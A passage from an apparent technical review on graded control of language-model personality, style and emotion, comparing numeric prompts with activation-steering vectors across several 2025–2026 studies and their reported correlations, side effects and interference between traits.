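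They tested Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and a Mistral model with 25 billion parameters. They moved one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, held the other four at 50 and had the model fill in two questionnaires. The Pearson correlation between the requested number and the questionnaire score was generally above 0.85, and it reached 0.99 for extraversion in Phi-4.

Llama 3 8B was much less reliable. With the short prompt, its correlation for openness was 0.49 on one questionnaire and −0.24 on the other, so a higher number tended to produce slightly lower openness on the second. With the longer prompt, its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.70 on one questionnaire and 0.03 on the other. Failures this large make it hard to say what the number in the prompt controls.

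Even a correlation of 0.85 does not show that the score rises in proportion to the setting. A model that gave one low score for every setting from 0 to 40 and one high score for every setting from 50 to 90 would have a correlation of 0.87.

Cho and Cheong also checked calibration. For each combination of model, prompt and scale, they gave 50 simulated characters random values for all five traits and compared the questionnaire scores with the values requested. They measured the difference by root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight. The best combination, Phi-4 with the short prompt and scores out of 10, had an error of 20.9 points on a 100-point scale.

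The best result for Llama 3 8B was an error of 29.6 points. If the random values were spread evenly over the scale, a character that always scored in the middle would have an error of about 30. The model did respond to the numbers in the earlier test, so part of the error probably comes from overshooting, for example scoring 95 when the prompt specifies 70. Varying all five traits at once may also have made the task harder.

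Scores out of 10 usually gave slightly smaller errors than finer scales, and a prompt that offers 101 settings gives the user fewer usable levels than that.

Requests for the maximum could fail too. Cho and Cheong asked Alpaca 7B, an older open model, for a neuroticism of 100 out of 100. With the short prompt it scored 2.73 out of 5, lower than the 3.01 it scored with no personality instruction. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing negative emotions. This can't be true of every model, because GPT-4o reached a median of 4.60 when Serapio-García and colleagues asked for extreme neuroticism.

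### A direction fitted to fictional characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions that would allow the same kind of graded control by steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in most steering experiments. They wanted examples with many different amounts of a trait, instead of a contrast between texts that show it and texts that don't.

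They began with 406 characters from fiction, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. The model filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character and explained each answer, which produced five trait scores and a description of the character's personality. The researchers then put these descriptions into prompts, asked the model ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

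s = w · a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the average activation, b is a constant and w is the set of weights that best predicts the score. The researchers used w as the steering vector. They repeated this with activations from three places: the last token of the prompt, the average over the whole prompt and the average over the model's answer.

To test steering, they gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and had it pick the five that suited it best. They added the vector at the last input token, in every layer, with different coefficients. The vector from the whole-prompt average worked best. As the coefficient rose, the choices moved from introverted to extraverted statements without reversing.

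The change came in jumps at unevenly spaced coefficients. Some jumps were inevitable because the number of extraverted statements in a choice of five must be a whole number from zero to five. The uneven spacing is a separate problem for users, because the same change in the coefficient could alter several answers or none.

The vector from the answers gave more gradual but less reliable changes. The vector from the last token did not steer reliably, although the last-token directions had cleanly separated adjectives for high and low levels of each trait when the researchers used them only to read the activations. A direction that detects a trait well may therefore be useless for controlling it. Directions that captured the most variation in the activations, without using the trait scores, also failed to steer.

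Frising and Balcells found that answers stayed coherent only for coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4 and degraded into gibberish outside that range. The limit seems approximate, since the sample answers they print at −0.5 and 0.5 still read fluently. It also applies only to this model and these vectors, because raw coefficients are hard to transfer to others.

In this setup, the vector's effect disappeared when the prompt already described a character. With a description of an extravert in the prompt, the model picked extraverted statements at every coefficient tested. A positive coefficient had little room to show an effect, but a strongly negative one should have pushed the choices towards introversion, and it did not.

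### From questionnaire answers to free writing

Questionnaires have a weakness as a test of prompted personality. A model that has been told it is talkative can correctly answer that it talks a lot by matching the two phrases, without any change in how it would write a letter or handle a complaint. Researchers still rely on questionnaires to test personality controls. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), which builds its sliders by steering, uses a 44-item questionnaire as its test of behaviour.

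To address this problem, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model from each of four families write social media posts under the same nine-level prompts. They then rated the results with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from a person's posts. The table shows the average rank correlation between the requested level and each measure.

| Model | Questionnaire | Posts |
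|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The adverbs clearly affected the posts too, so the questionnaire results did not come only from matching phrases. But in every model, the posts followed the order of the levels less closely than the questionnaire answers did. The questionnaire also poorly predicted which model would do better in its posts. Flan-PaLM 540B beat Mixtral on the questionnaire but did worse in its posts, where its correlation for openness was 0.47, down from 0.96 on the questionnaire.

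Some of the lower correlation may come from errors by the rating program, which estimates personality from short texts. But a model can also raise its rating by copying words from the prompt. When Flan-PaLM 540B wrote as an extremely neurotic person, its most frequent words included "depressed" and "nervous", both on the list of adjectives for high neuroticism. Posts full of such words may be rated highly neurotic without convincingly portraying an anxious person.

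Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated questionnaire scores directly with the ratings of the posts. The average correlation was 0.67, against 0.38 in earlier research on people. The prompts spread the models evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle. A wider spread tends to raise a correlation, so the higher figure does not show that questionnaires predict a model's behaviour better than a person's.

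Numbers had a weaker effect on free text. Cho and Cheong gave pairs of simulated characters random trait values and had them talk for 20 turns, using the prompts that had done best on the questionnaires. Three models then judged which character had more of a given trait, or whether the two were about equal. They were right between 35% and 47% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Many pairs probably had similar values, which would make the task hard for any judge. Still, a reader of these conversations often couldn't tell which character had the higher number.

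Frising and Balcells saw little effect from steering in free writing. They asked the model to describe a difficult decision, calm an unhappy customer and name the primary colours. The answers varied, but the variation did not clearly track extraversion. The researchers read these answers but did not score them, so they could have missed a subtle change. They also point out that a situation such as a customer complaint may determine the tone by itself, much as the character descriptions did.

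### Steering that did reach free writing

Frising and Balcells's steering method may partly explain the failure. *The Steerable Self*, a 2026 ICML paper, compared several interventions on Big Five traits in small Llama models. Activation addition, using a difference-of-means vector, gave the most consistent response in both directions and raised a judge model's average scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering with a trained probe's direction nor removing a direction from the activations reliably changed behaviour.

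In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found much stronger effects across 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, they collected 500 first-person statements that express it, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite. They averaged the activations for each group and used half the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. A coefficient of 1 therefore shifts activations by the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to either one.

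They raised the coefficient in whole steps until the answers stopped being fluent. To measure the trait, they asked the model what it would do in everyday situations, such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. GPT-5.1 rated the final answers from 1 to 5.

Blas and colleagues also tested a prompt that describes someone with the trait or its opposite. Steering gave a wider range than the prompt in 11 of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average distance between the high and low settings was 3.1 points with steering and 2.7 with the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the prompt gave the wider range, 3.0 points against 1.5. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* had earlier found that the prompt did better than steering with similar vectors. Blas and colleagues argue that such comparisons covered too few coefficients, in units that made the best strength hard to find.

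In the open-ended test, vectors computed from the full statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons. Vectors computed by the same subtraction, but from the activations behind yes-or-no answers about those statements, were strongest in 1.2%. Four kinds of vector based on trained probes were strongest in at most 2.1% each, but these also came from the yes-or-no answers. So the texts used to find a direction may matter more than the choice between regression and subtraction.

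The researchers also found that adding the vector at every token of the answer worked better than adding it at every second, third or fourth token. Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the input, which could help explain why longer answers barely changed.

When Blas and colleagues used prompting and steering together to push towards the same end of a trait, the combination beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. A vector can therefore strengthen a prompt's effect even if, as in the extravert test, it can't always reverse it.

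### A nearly straight response

Blas and colleagues then tested whether intermediate coefficients gave intermediate amounts of a trait. They excluded one model in which steering had mostly failed and tried ten evenly spaced coefficients, from zero to the strongest useful setting, on the other 13. This produced 130 response curves, one for each end of each trait in each model. They fitted a straight line to each curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

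R² was at least 0.85 in 116 of the 130 curves and at least 0.95 in 62. A curve that simply jumped from one level to another halfway along would have an R² of about 0.76, so most of these curves must have had real intermediate levels. For numbers in prompts, squaring the correlations that Cho and Cheong report gives an R² of at least 0.85 in 48 of 90 cases. This comparison favours steering, because Blas and colleagues had already chosen the best layer and coefficient range for each trait, while Cho and Cheong counted every prompt they tried.

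The scoring in the coefficient sweeps may also be circular, because Blas and colleagues used classifiers trained on the same statements they had used to build the steering vectors. These classifiers may register a steady drift towards the style of those statements where a reader would see personality change less evenly. Blas and colleagues describe the classifiers as biased, and they used GPT-5.1 for the comparison with prompting. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long and began with "I would", so they are more like questionnaire responses than like a story or a long conversation.

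Steering one trait often moved others. When the researchers tracked the four traits they were not trying to change, more than half of those curves also had an R² of at least 0.75. A user who turns up extraversion may therefore get a steady change in agreeableness too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports a related limit, that steering works well for style cues but not for whole identities.

Questionnaires would have been a poor way to find the best settings in these experiments. In the open-ended answers, steering usually worked best in the middle layers and became stronger when the researchers added the vector at more tokens, but they found neither pattern in the questionnaire answers. A developer who tuned the coefficient on a questionnaire could therefore pick the wrong layer for the text that users will read.

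Blas and colleagues asked for each trait or its opposite in their prompts, but never for "a bit" of it. Their results are good evidence that steering can match the range of trait strength that prompts produce in short answers. They don't show whether ten coefficients would give more even steps than nine well-chosen descriptions.

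## Two traits at once: prompted levels of humour, politeness and formality

A user may want an email that is very polite but only slightly formal, or a persuasive argument with few jokes. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow two such settings in one prompt. Models that controlled a single trait well often controlled it less well when the prompt named a second one. Steering has a similar problem, because the vectors for two traits can interfere with each other.

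### Five levels, written as fractions

Labroo and colleagues studied six traits in three pairs: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They chose pairs in which readers can tell the two traits apart, so that a request for high clarity and low politeness makes sense. The main models were Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Each model argued for a claim, continued a short story and turned a few items of data into a sentence, with 75 inputs per task.

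The prompts set the levels with numbers rather than adverbs. For one trait, the wording is "Desired Concept Level: 1/4", followed by a note that 0/4 means the trait is absent and 4/4 means as much of it as possible. For two traits, it is "Concept A at level 2/4 and Concept B at level 4/4". Levels 1 to 3 have no description, so the model has to infer what a quarter of the maximum humour would be. The results therefore apply more to numerical settings like Zhang and colleagues' "formality: 2/7" than to words such as "slightly".

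For each input, the model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of texts in both orders and picked the one with more of the trait. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking, computed its Spearman correlation with the requested levels and averaged the result over the 75 inputs.

They did this under three conditions. In the first, the prompt named only one trait. In the second, it also named the other trait and held it at a fixed level while the first varied from 0 to 4, and they averaged the results over all five fixed levels. In the third, the other trait had a random level in each text.

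### The second trait does harm even at a fixed level

With one trait in the prompt, Gemma and Qwen had correlations of at least 0.87 for every trait except clarity. Gemma's correlation for formality in stories rounded to 1.00. Llama's correlations for the same five traits were weaker, between 0.66 and 0.93. The table shows the averages over all six traits and three tasks.

| Model | One trait | Second trait fixed | Second trait random |
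|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Adding a second trait at a fixed level lowered the correlation in 52 of the 54 combinations of model, task and trait. When Llama wrote sentences from data, its correlation for humour was 0.73 with humour alone, 0.31 with persuasiveness added at a fixed level and 0.17 with persuasiveness added at a random level. Qwen's correlations fell much less. In its stories, the correlation for humour fell from 0.92 to 0.90.

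Most of the loss appeared even when the second trait was held at a fixed level, so the effect of changes in that trait on the first can explain only a small part of it. If persuasive texts seem less funny, for example, random levels of persuasiveness would scramble the humour ranking, but a fixed level would affect all five texts in much the same way. The models may have trouble following two numerical instructions at once, whatever the traits. Labroo and colleagues did not test whether an unrelated extra instruction, such as a word limit, would cause a similar loss.

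Some of the loss came from strange requests, such as one for a completely unclear sentence about a basketball player, which leaves little room for degrees of politeness. When Gemma wrote sentences from data, its correlation for politeness was 0.94 with clarity at level 4 but only 0.42 with clarity at level 0. Its correlation for assertiveness was 0.28 with formality at level 0 and at least 0.74 at every other level. Strange requests don't explain all of the loss, though, because when Gemma wrote arguments, it controlled assertiveness best with formality at level 0.

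Clarity was hard to control even when it was the only trait being adjusted. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02. Gemma 3 4B, one of three smaller models in the appendix, had −0.33 on the same task, so requests for more clarity tended to produce less of it. Models may write clearly by default and have difficulty writing unclearly when prompted to, which would leave the judge with five texts of similar clarity to rank.

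### What a ranking of five texts leaves out

With five texts and no ties, the Spearman correlation reduces to

r = 1 − Σd² / 20

where d is the difference between a text's requested rank and its judged rank. If one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, r is 0.9. If the order is random, r averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Llama's correlations for clarity in arguments had a standard deviation of 0.52 around their mean of −0.02, which is about what one would get by shuffling the texts. For humour with persuasiveness fixed, a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.50 suggest that Llama put the levels in good order for some inputs and in nearly reverse order for others.

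A ranking also ignores how much of the trait each text has. One input was "Sundiata Gaines", "TEAM" and "Georgia". With humour as the only trait, Llama wrote a plain sentence at level 0 and, at level 4, a joke that the player's team spirit was "as strong as the peach cobbler at the local diner". With persuasiveness fixed at level 3, it wrote the same joke, word for word, at humour level 0. Five texts that start from that joke could still have a perfect correlation if each was slightly funnier than the last. The correlations may therefore understate how much the second trait interferes.

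The correlations can also be high when some levels don't differ. In one sample, Llama wrote exactly the same story for persuasiveness levels 2 and 3. If the other three stories were in the right order, the correlation would still be about 0.97.

In a small check of the judge, GPT-4.1, three people each looked at six of its rankings and marked whether they agreed. Counting partial agreement as half a point, they gave it 14 points out of 18. They saw GPT-4.1's ranking before giving their opinion, and all the rankings were for single traits.

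The judge may also have had trouble separating style from subject. In the example prompt that Labroo and colleagues print, GPT-4.1 must choose the more formal of two arguments against identity checks on social media. Both arguments discuss whether such checks would make social media too formal, so the model that wrote them apparently treated formality partly as a topic.

### Measuring the changes nobody asked for

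Labroo and colleagues scored one trait at a time. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treated each text as a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space" of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated each score with a formula rather than a judge model. Reading difficulty is a US school grade that rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The researchers rescaled every dimension to run from 0 to 1.

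The researchers asked models to rewrite 64 texts, including news articles, social media posts and passages from novels, with 32 different requests per text. Each request changed three of the four dimensions. This time the prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no adverb in between. The researchers grouped requested and actual changes into these same bands before scoring them, so that models would not be penalised for the vagueness of the words.

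Let z₀ be the original text's position, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The gap between z* and ẑ is the total error, and it has one part along the requested direction and another at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (length of the part along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (length of the part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change, relative to the size of that change. Orthogonality, as Chang and colleagues call the second measure, is the share of the model's actual movement that was perpendicular to the requested change.

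Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more formality and no change in reading difficulty, and the rewrite gains 0.3 in both. Ignoring the bands, miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because formality rose by a quarter less than requested. The side-effect score is the unrequested 0.3 change in reading difficulty divided by the straight-line distance the rewrite moved, 0.42, which gives 0.71.

The best models had similar results. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.718 for side effects, so a typical rewrite changed about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version, but side effects barely improved with size. The pattern was similar in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models, the newest of which date from 2025.

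The name "side effects" is slightly misleading because the measure also penalises a wrong balance between the requested changes. A rewrite that became much longer but only a little more formal would score badly even if the fourth dimension did not change.

Formality and reading difficulty were hard to change separately. When users asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal, and requests for formality could raise reading difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was asked to make a social media post more formal and easier to read. It changed the opening "well this happened last night" to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night", and the reading difficulty of the whole post rose from grade 6.0 to grade 13.2. Nearly all of the increase came from longer words, as the average number of syllables per word rose from 1.1 to 1.7. The researchers chose this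 example because further training fixed it so well, so it is probably more extreme than most.

Errors were generally larger when a request went against the usual link between the two traits. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median total error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions.

### Better prompts fixed the amount more than the direction

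Chang and colleagues tried several other prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Their standard prompt included an instruction not to change anything else about the text. Removing this instruction and adding specific advice, such as combining short sentences, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Replacing the adverbs with a scale from 1 to 10 gave only minor improvements, as did asking the model to explain its edits first. Side effects on other traits remained large with every prompt, even when miscalibration fell.

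Llama 3.1 8B could produce rewrites closer to the target, but it rarely did so on the first try. Keeping the closest of four sampled rewrites gave it a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. Further gains took many more rewrites, since doubling the number never reduced the error by more than 0.031.

They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, rewarding it for landing near the target. The average error on these two traits fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The trained model made the social media post more formal while keeping it at grade 5.8, partly by shortening the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. This shows that the two traits can be controlled separately, at least as the formulas measure them.

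Average side effects, however, rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model had an advantage on this measure because it had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Chang and colleagues also report that requests to move the two traits in opposite directions no longer caused more side effects than requests to move them together. The gap closed mainly because side effects grew from 0.216 to 0.322 when the traits were moved together. For opposite directions, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

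### Why two steering vectors interfere

The obvious way to steer two traits is to add both vectors:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

If two steering vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, adding them with coefficients α₁ and α₂ moves the activation by α₁ + α₂ cos θ along the first direction. Changing the coefficient for one trait therefore also changes how strongly the other is steered, unless the directions are at right angles.

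The directions for two traits often aren't perpendicular. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the directions for five conversational tones at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". With both coefficients at 1, steering towards "concise" and "expert" together would move the activation only 0.55 along each direction, while "casual" and "empathetic" together would move it 1.46. A developer could raise both coefficients to 1.82 to move the activation by 1 along both "concise" and "expert", but the combined push would then be almost twice as long as for either tone alone, and longer pushes are more likely to make the text incoherent.

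Vectors also differ in length before rescaling. Among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues tested, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate if the vectors were added without rescaling.

The effect on text can be large. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that was warm without being sycophantic, as a therapist should be. Before steering, it scored 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone cut this to 26.5%, and adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30%. When the researchers changed coordinates to give each trait its own axis, warmth reached 42% at the same level of sycophancy, which was still lower than without steering. Some of the overlap may lie in the traits themselves, since agreeing with people is one way of being warm to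 them.

### K-Steering: a direction that depends on the activation

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, proposed a method called K-Steering that does not add fixed vectors. They train a small neural network to recognise several traits from a model's activations. During generation, they compute which change in the current activation would most increase the network's scores for the wanted traits, and move the activation that way:

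h ← h + α∇S(h)

Here S is the network's average score for the wanted traits minus its average score for any unwanted ones, and ∇S is the gradient, the direction in which S rises fastest. The coefficient α still sets the size of the push, but because the gradient depends on h, the push can differ from one text to another and reflect how the traits interact.

The researchers tested combinations of one, two and three traits, drawn from six conversational tones and ten debating styles, on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they searched for the largest α at which GPT-4o mini still rated the text as coherent. They compared K-Steering with an average of the difference-of-means vectors. To measure success, they used a second network that estimated the probability of each trait from the model's final layer.

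K-Steering raised the probabilities of the wanted traits more than the averaged vectors did in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the tones in OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering's gain was 0.37 with one tone, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three, compared with 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04 for the averaged vectors.

Part of this decline probably comes from the measure rather than from growing interference between tones. The probabilities of the six tones add up to 1, so when a text should have three tones, their average probability can't exceed one third. Before steering, it is one sixth, averaged over all combinations. The largest possible average gain is therefore about 0.17 for three tones, compared with 0.83 for one. As a share of the largest possible gain, K-Steering did no worse with three tones than with one.

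The evidence for K-Steering was weaker when a judge model rated the texts themselves. Oozeer and colleagues used the combinations on which the network had measured the biggest differences between the methods, and the judge rated K-Steering better in 10 of 15 cases. With three traits it did so in only two of five, so the advantage over averaged vectors is doubtful for the combinations where a better method would be most useful. Steering at every layer instead of one produced no clear winner.

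### Steering still lacks a test with graded levels

Later studies disagree about how bad the interference is. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that using two vectors at once reduced trait expression by at least 15% with every method tried. One trait often dominated, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simply adding the vectors works reliably if each is applied at its own best layer and strength. The choice of traits may explain much of the disagreement. The second paper combined output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, which have less in common than two personality traits or two tones of voice.

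Another option is to train each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted, as in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. Without this step, the method succeeded much less often at setting several traits together. However, a vector trained this way suits a particular combination and may need retraining when the combination changes.

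Most of these experiments tested whether several traits could appear together, but did not try to combine a little of one with a lot of another. K-Steering used the highest strength that kept the output coherent for each combination. Ghasemi and colleagues avoid interference by rotating the activation towards a combined direction. They report more balanced results than earlier training-free methods, but their rotation has no coefficient for setting a level.

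Zhang and colleagues' test of seven levels, which included combinations of attributes, comes closest to a direct comparison. They set the level either with a number in the prompt or with a coefficient on the log-probabilities. Both methods did worse over the whole test than for single attributes, but the coefficient still did better than the number. This result may not apply to vectors added to the activations, because the coefficient scales the effect of a written instruction.

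## Emotion and sentiment: how readers' ratings move as the coefficient rises

Experiments on emotional tone provide some of the best evidence that a steering coefficient can work as a graded control. In the main experiment, people, rather than a judge model, rated the texts, and their ratings rose fairly steadily with the coefficient for four of the six emotions. Ratings of joy rose and then fell, ratings of surprise hardly changed, and the strongest settings made the texts harder to understand. A study of sentiment in news summaries also found that steering works well over a limited range, and that a single phrase in the prompt can match the effect of a moderate coefficient.

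### Eight settings and 190 readers

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a model towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored because it had responded better to steering than the standard Llama 3 8B in early tests. They built difference-of-means vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, contrasting each target emotion with all the other categories.

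They added the vector at every layer with the same coefficient, λ, which ran from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They stopped there because higher values had often produced badly degraded text. The same λ would have had a different effect if they had steered fewer layers.

For each of 19 prompts, such as a request to compare coffee with tea, the model wrote one text per emotion and setting. Ten people read all the texts for each prompt, for a total of 190 readers. They rated how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions, from 0 to 7, and how comprehensible it was. All had passed a test of recognising emotions in text, so they may notice tone more readily than most readers.

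### Which emotions rose, peaked or stayed flat

The table shows the average rating of the target emotion at each setting for the five emotions that responded.

| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
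| Sadness | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |

Disgust and fear both rose overall, but only disgust never fell from one step to the next. About 62% of the increase in disgust came between coefficients of 0.15 and 0.25, while the first step and the step from 0.25 to 0.30 added almost nothing. A developer who wanted five evenly spaced levels of disgust would have to place most of the settings in the middle of the range.

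Readers' ratings of joy peaked at a coefficient of 0.30, then fell 0.80 points at the next setting. Joy started much higher than the other emotions because the model's ordinary writing is already fairly cheerful, and its ratings rose most with the first small increase in the coefficient. Ratings of anger and sadness also peaked at 0.30 but fell much less afterwards.

Steering did not work well for surprise, which readers rated 1.47 on average without steering and 1.18 at the strongest setting. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the researchers had 5,839 comments labelled as surprise but only 814 for fear and 881 for disgust, which both worked well.

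Some of the small reversals may be noise, though the fall in joy is harder to explain that way. At λ = 0 the text for a given prompt was the same whatever the target emotion, so each reader rated it six times. The average ratings for these identical texts differed by up to 0.23 points, so the dip in fear at 0.15 and the final fall in sadness are too small to mean much. The dip in anger at 0.15 is larger, at 0.34 points, but each average comes from only 19 texts, and a few unusually mild ones could have caused it.

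A straight line accounts for at least 91% of the variation in readers' average ratings for disgust, fear, anger and sadness, and 65% for joy. Blas and colleagues found similarly linear trends for personality, but their scoring may have been circular, whereas these ratings came from people who had no connection with the vectors.

### Stronger emotion made the text harder to understand

Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15, because comprehensibility fell noticeably at higher settings. These are the average comprehensibility ratings for three of the emotions:

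| λ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
| Fear | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Anger | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |

Comprehensibility fell much less when the target was joy or sadness.

At the recommended limit of 0.15, ratings for the four negative emotions had risen by only 29% to 41% of their total increase, and joy by 60%. A developer who could accept a moderate loss of clarity might go up to 0.25, where disgust, fear and anger had reached 80% to 92% of their total increase. Going further makes little sense for disgust, because its rating rose by only 0.32 points between 0.25 and 0.35, while comprehensibility fell by 1.89.

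Models also differ in how much of a trait steering can add before the text degrades. Jin and colleagues looked for the strongest expression of three persona traits that ordinary steering vectors could achieve while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Averaged across the traits, the score was 41.9 for a Llama model, 64.0 for a Qwen model and 68.2 for a Gemma model.

### Steering towards disgust also made texts angry

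Readers often saw emotions other than the one targeted. At λ = 0.25, steering towards disgust produced an average anger rating of 2.97, and steering towards anger produced 2.95. Steering towards disgust therefore raised anger about as much as steering towards anger did, although it raised disgust much further.

Part of the reason may be that steering changed what the texts were about as well as how they sounded. The printed examples don't fit Diallo and colleagues' comparison of style to a filter that leaves the facts alone. Without steering, the model described a 1980s family who ate spaghetti and watched television together. Steered towards anger with a coefficient of 0.2, it described parents who could not afford a washing machine and children who wore the same clothes every day. The narration is fairly calm, and a reader could reasonably find the story sad or disgusting as well as angry.

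Individual readers also disagreed. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. For the five emotions that responded to steering, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single reader and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten readers. A coefficient can therefore set a text's average impression on a group much more reliably than its impression on one person.

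### An automatic classifier followed the same trends with a different scale

The researchers also scored the texts with a classifier that estimates the probability of each emotion. For each emotion, they correlated the classifier's average scores with the average human ratings across the eight settings. The correlation was at least 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. The mean was 0.776. The paper's abstract presents this mean as agreement about text quality, but the researchers calculated it from the emotion ratings.

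Despite the high correlations, the classifier's scores for disgust and fear came close to their maximum of 1 at the top setting, while the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. A developer who relied on the classifier might conclude that the emotion could not be made much stronger, even though readers' ratings still had room to rise.

The classifier's scores for anger also differed from the human ratings. They rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 and peaked at λ = 0.20, whereas the human ratings kept rising until λ = 0.30. The classifier labelled much of the change as disgust instead.

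The researchers had the model that wrote the texts rate their comprehensibility. Its scores began to fall at about the same settings as the human ratings, which suggests that an automatic check can find the point where the text starts to deteriorate.

### What three settings can show

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (August 2026), Yong, Chang and colleagues tested eight emotions on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered only the final layer, with coefficients of 5, 10 and 50. For each emotion, the models answered questions about 80 situations, such as an argument with a partner over money. GPT-4o rated the strength of the emotion from 0 to 100.

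The researchers computed their steering vectors in an unusual way. According to the paper, they subtracted the average shift between neutral and emotional answers, which would normally be the steering vector itself. They then removed the main directions of the remaining variation and took the strongest direction left. It is not obvious why this direction should represent the emotion, so the results may not apply to ordinary steering vectors.

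The average score rose at each setting in all three models, and the researchers describe the relationship as clear and monotonic. The curves for single emotions were less regular:

| Model and emotion | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of eight | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, disgust | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, anticipation | 70.5 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
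| Llama 3.1 8B, average of eight | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, disgust | 51.3 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, readers' ratings of disgust hardly changed until the coefficient was somewhere above 10, while ratings of anticipation rose mostly between 5 and 10 and then levelled off. Averaging the emotions turns these separate jumps into a gradual rise, but a user who adjusts one emotion would see a jump.

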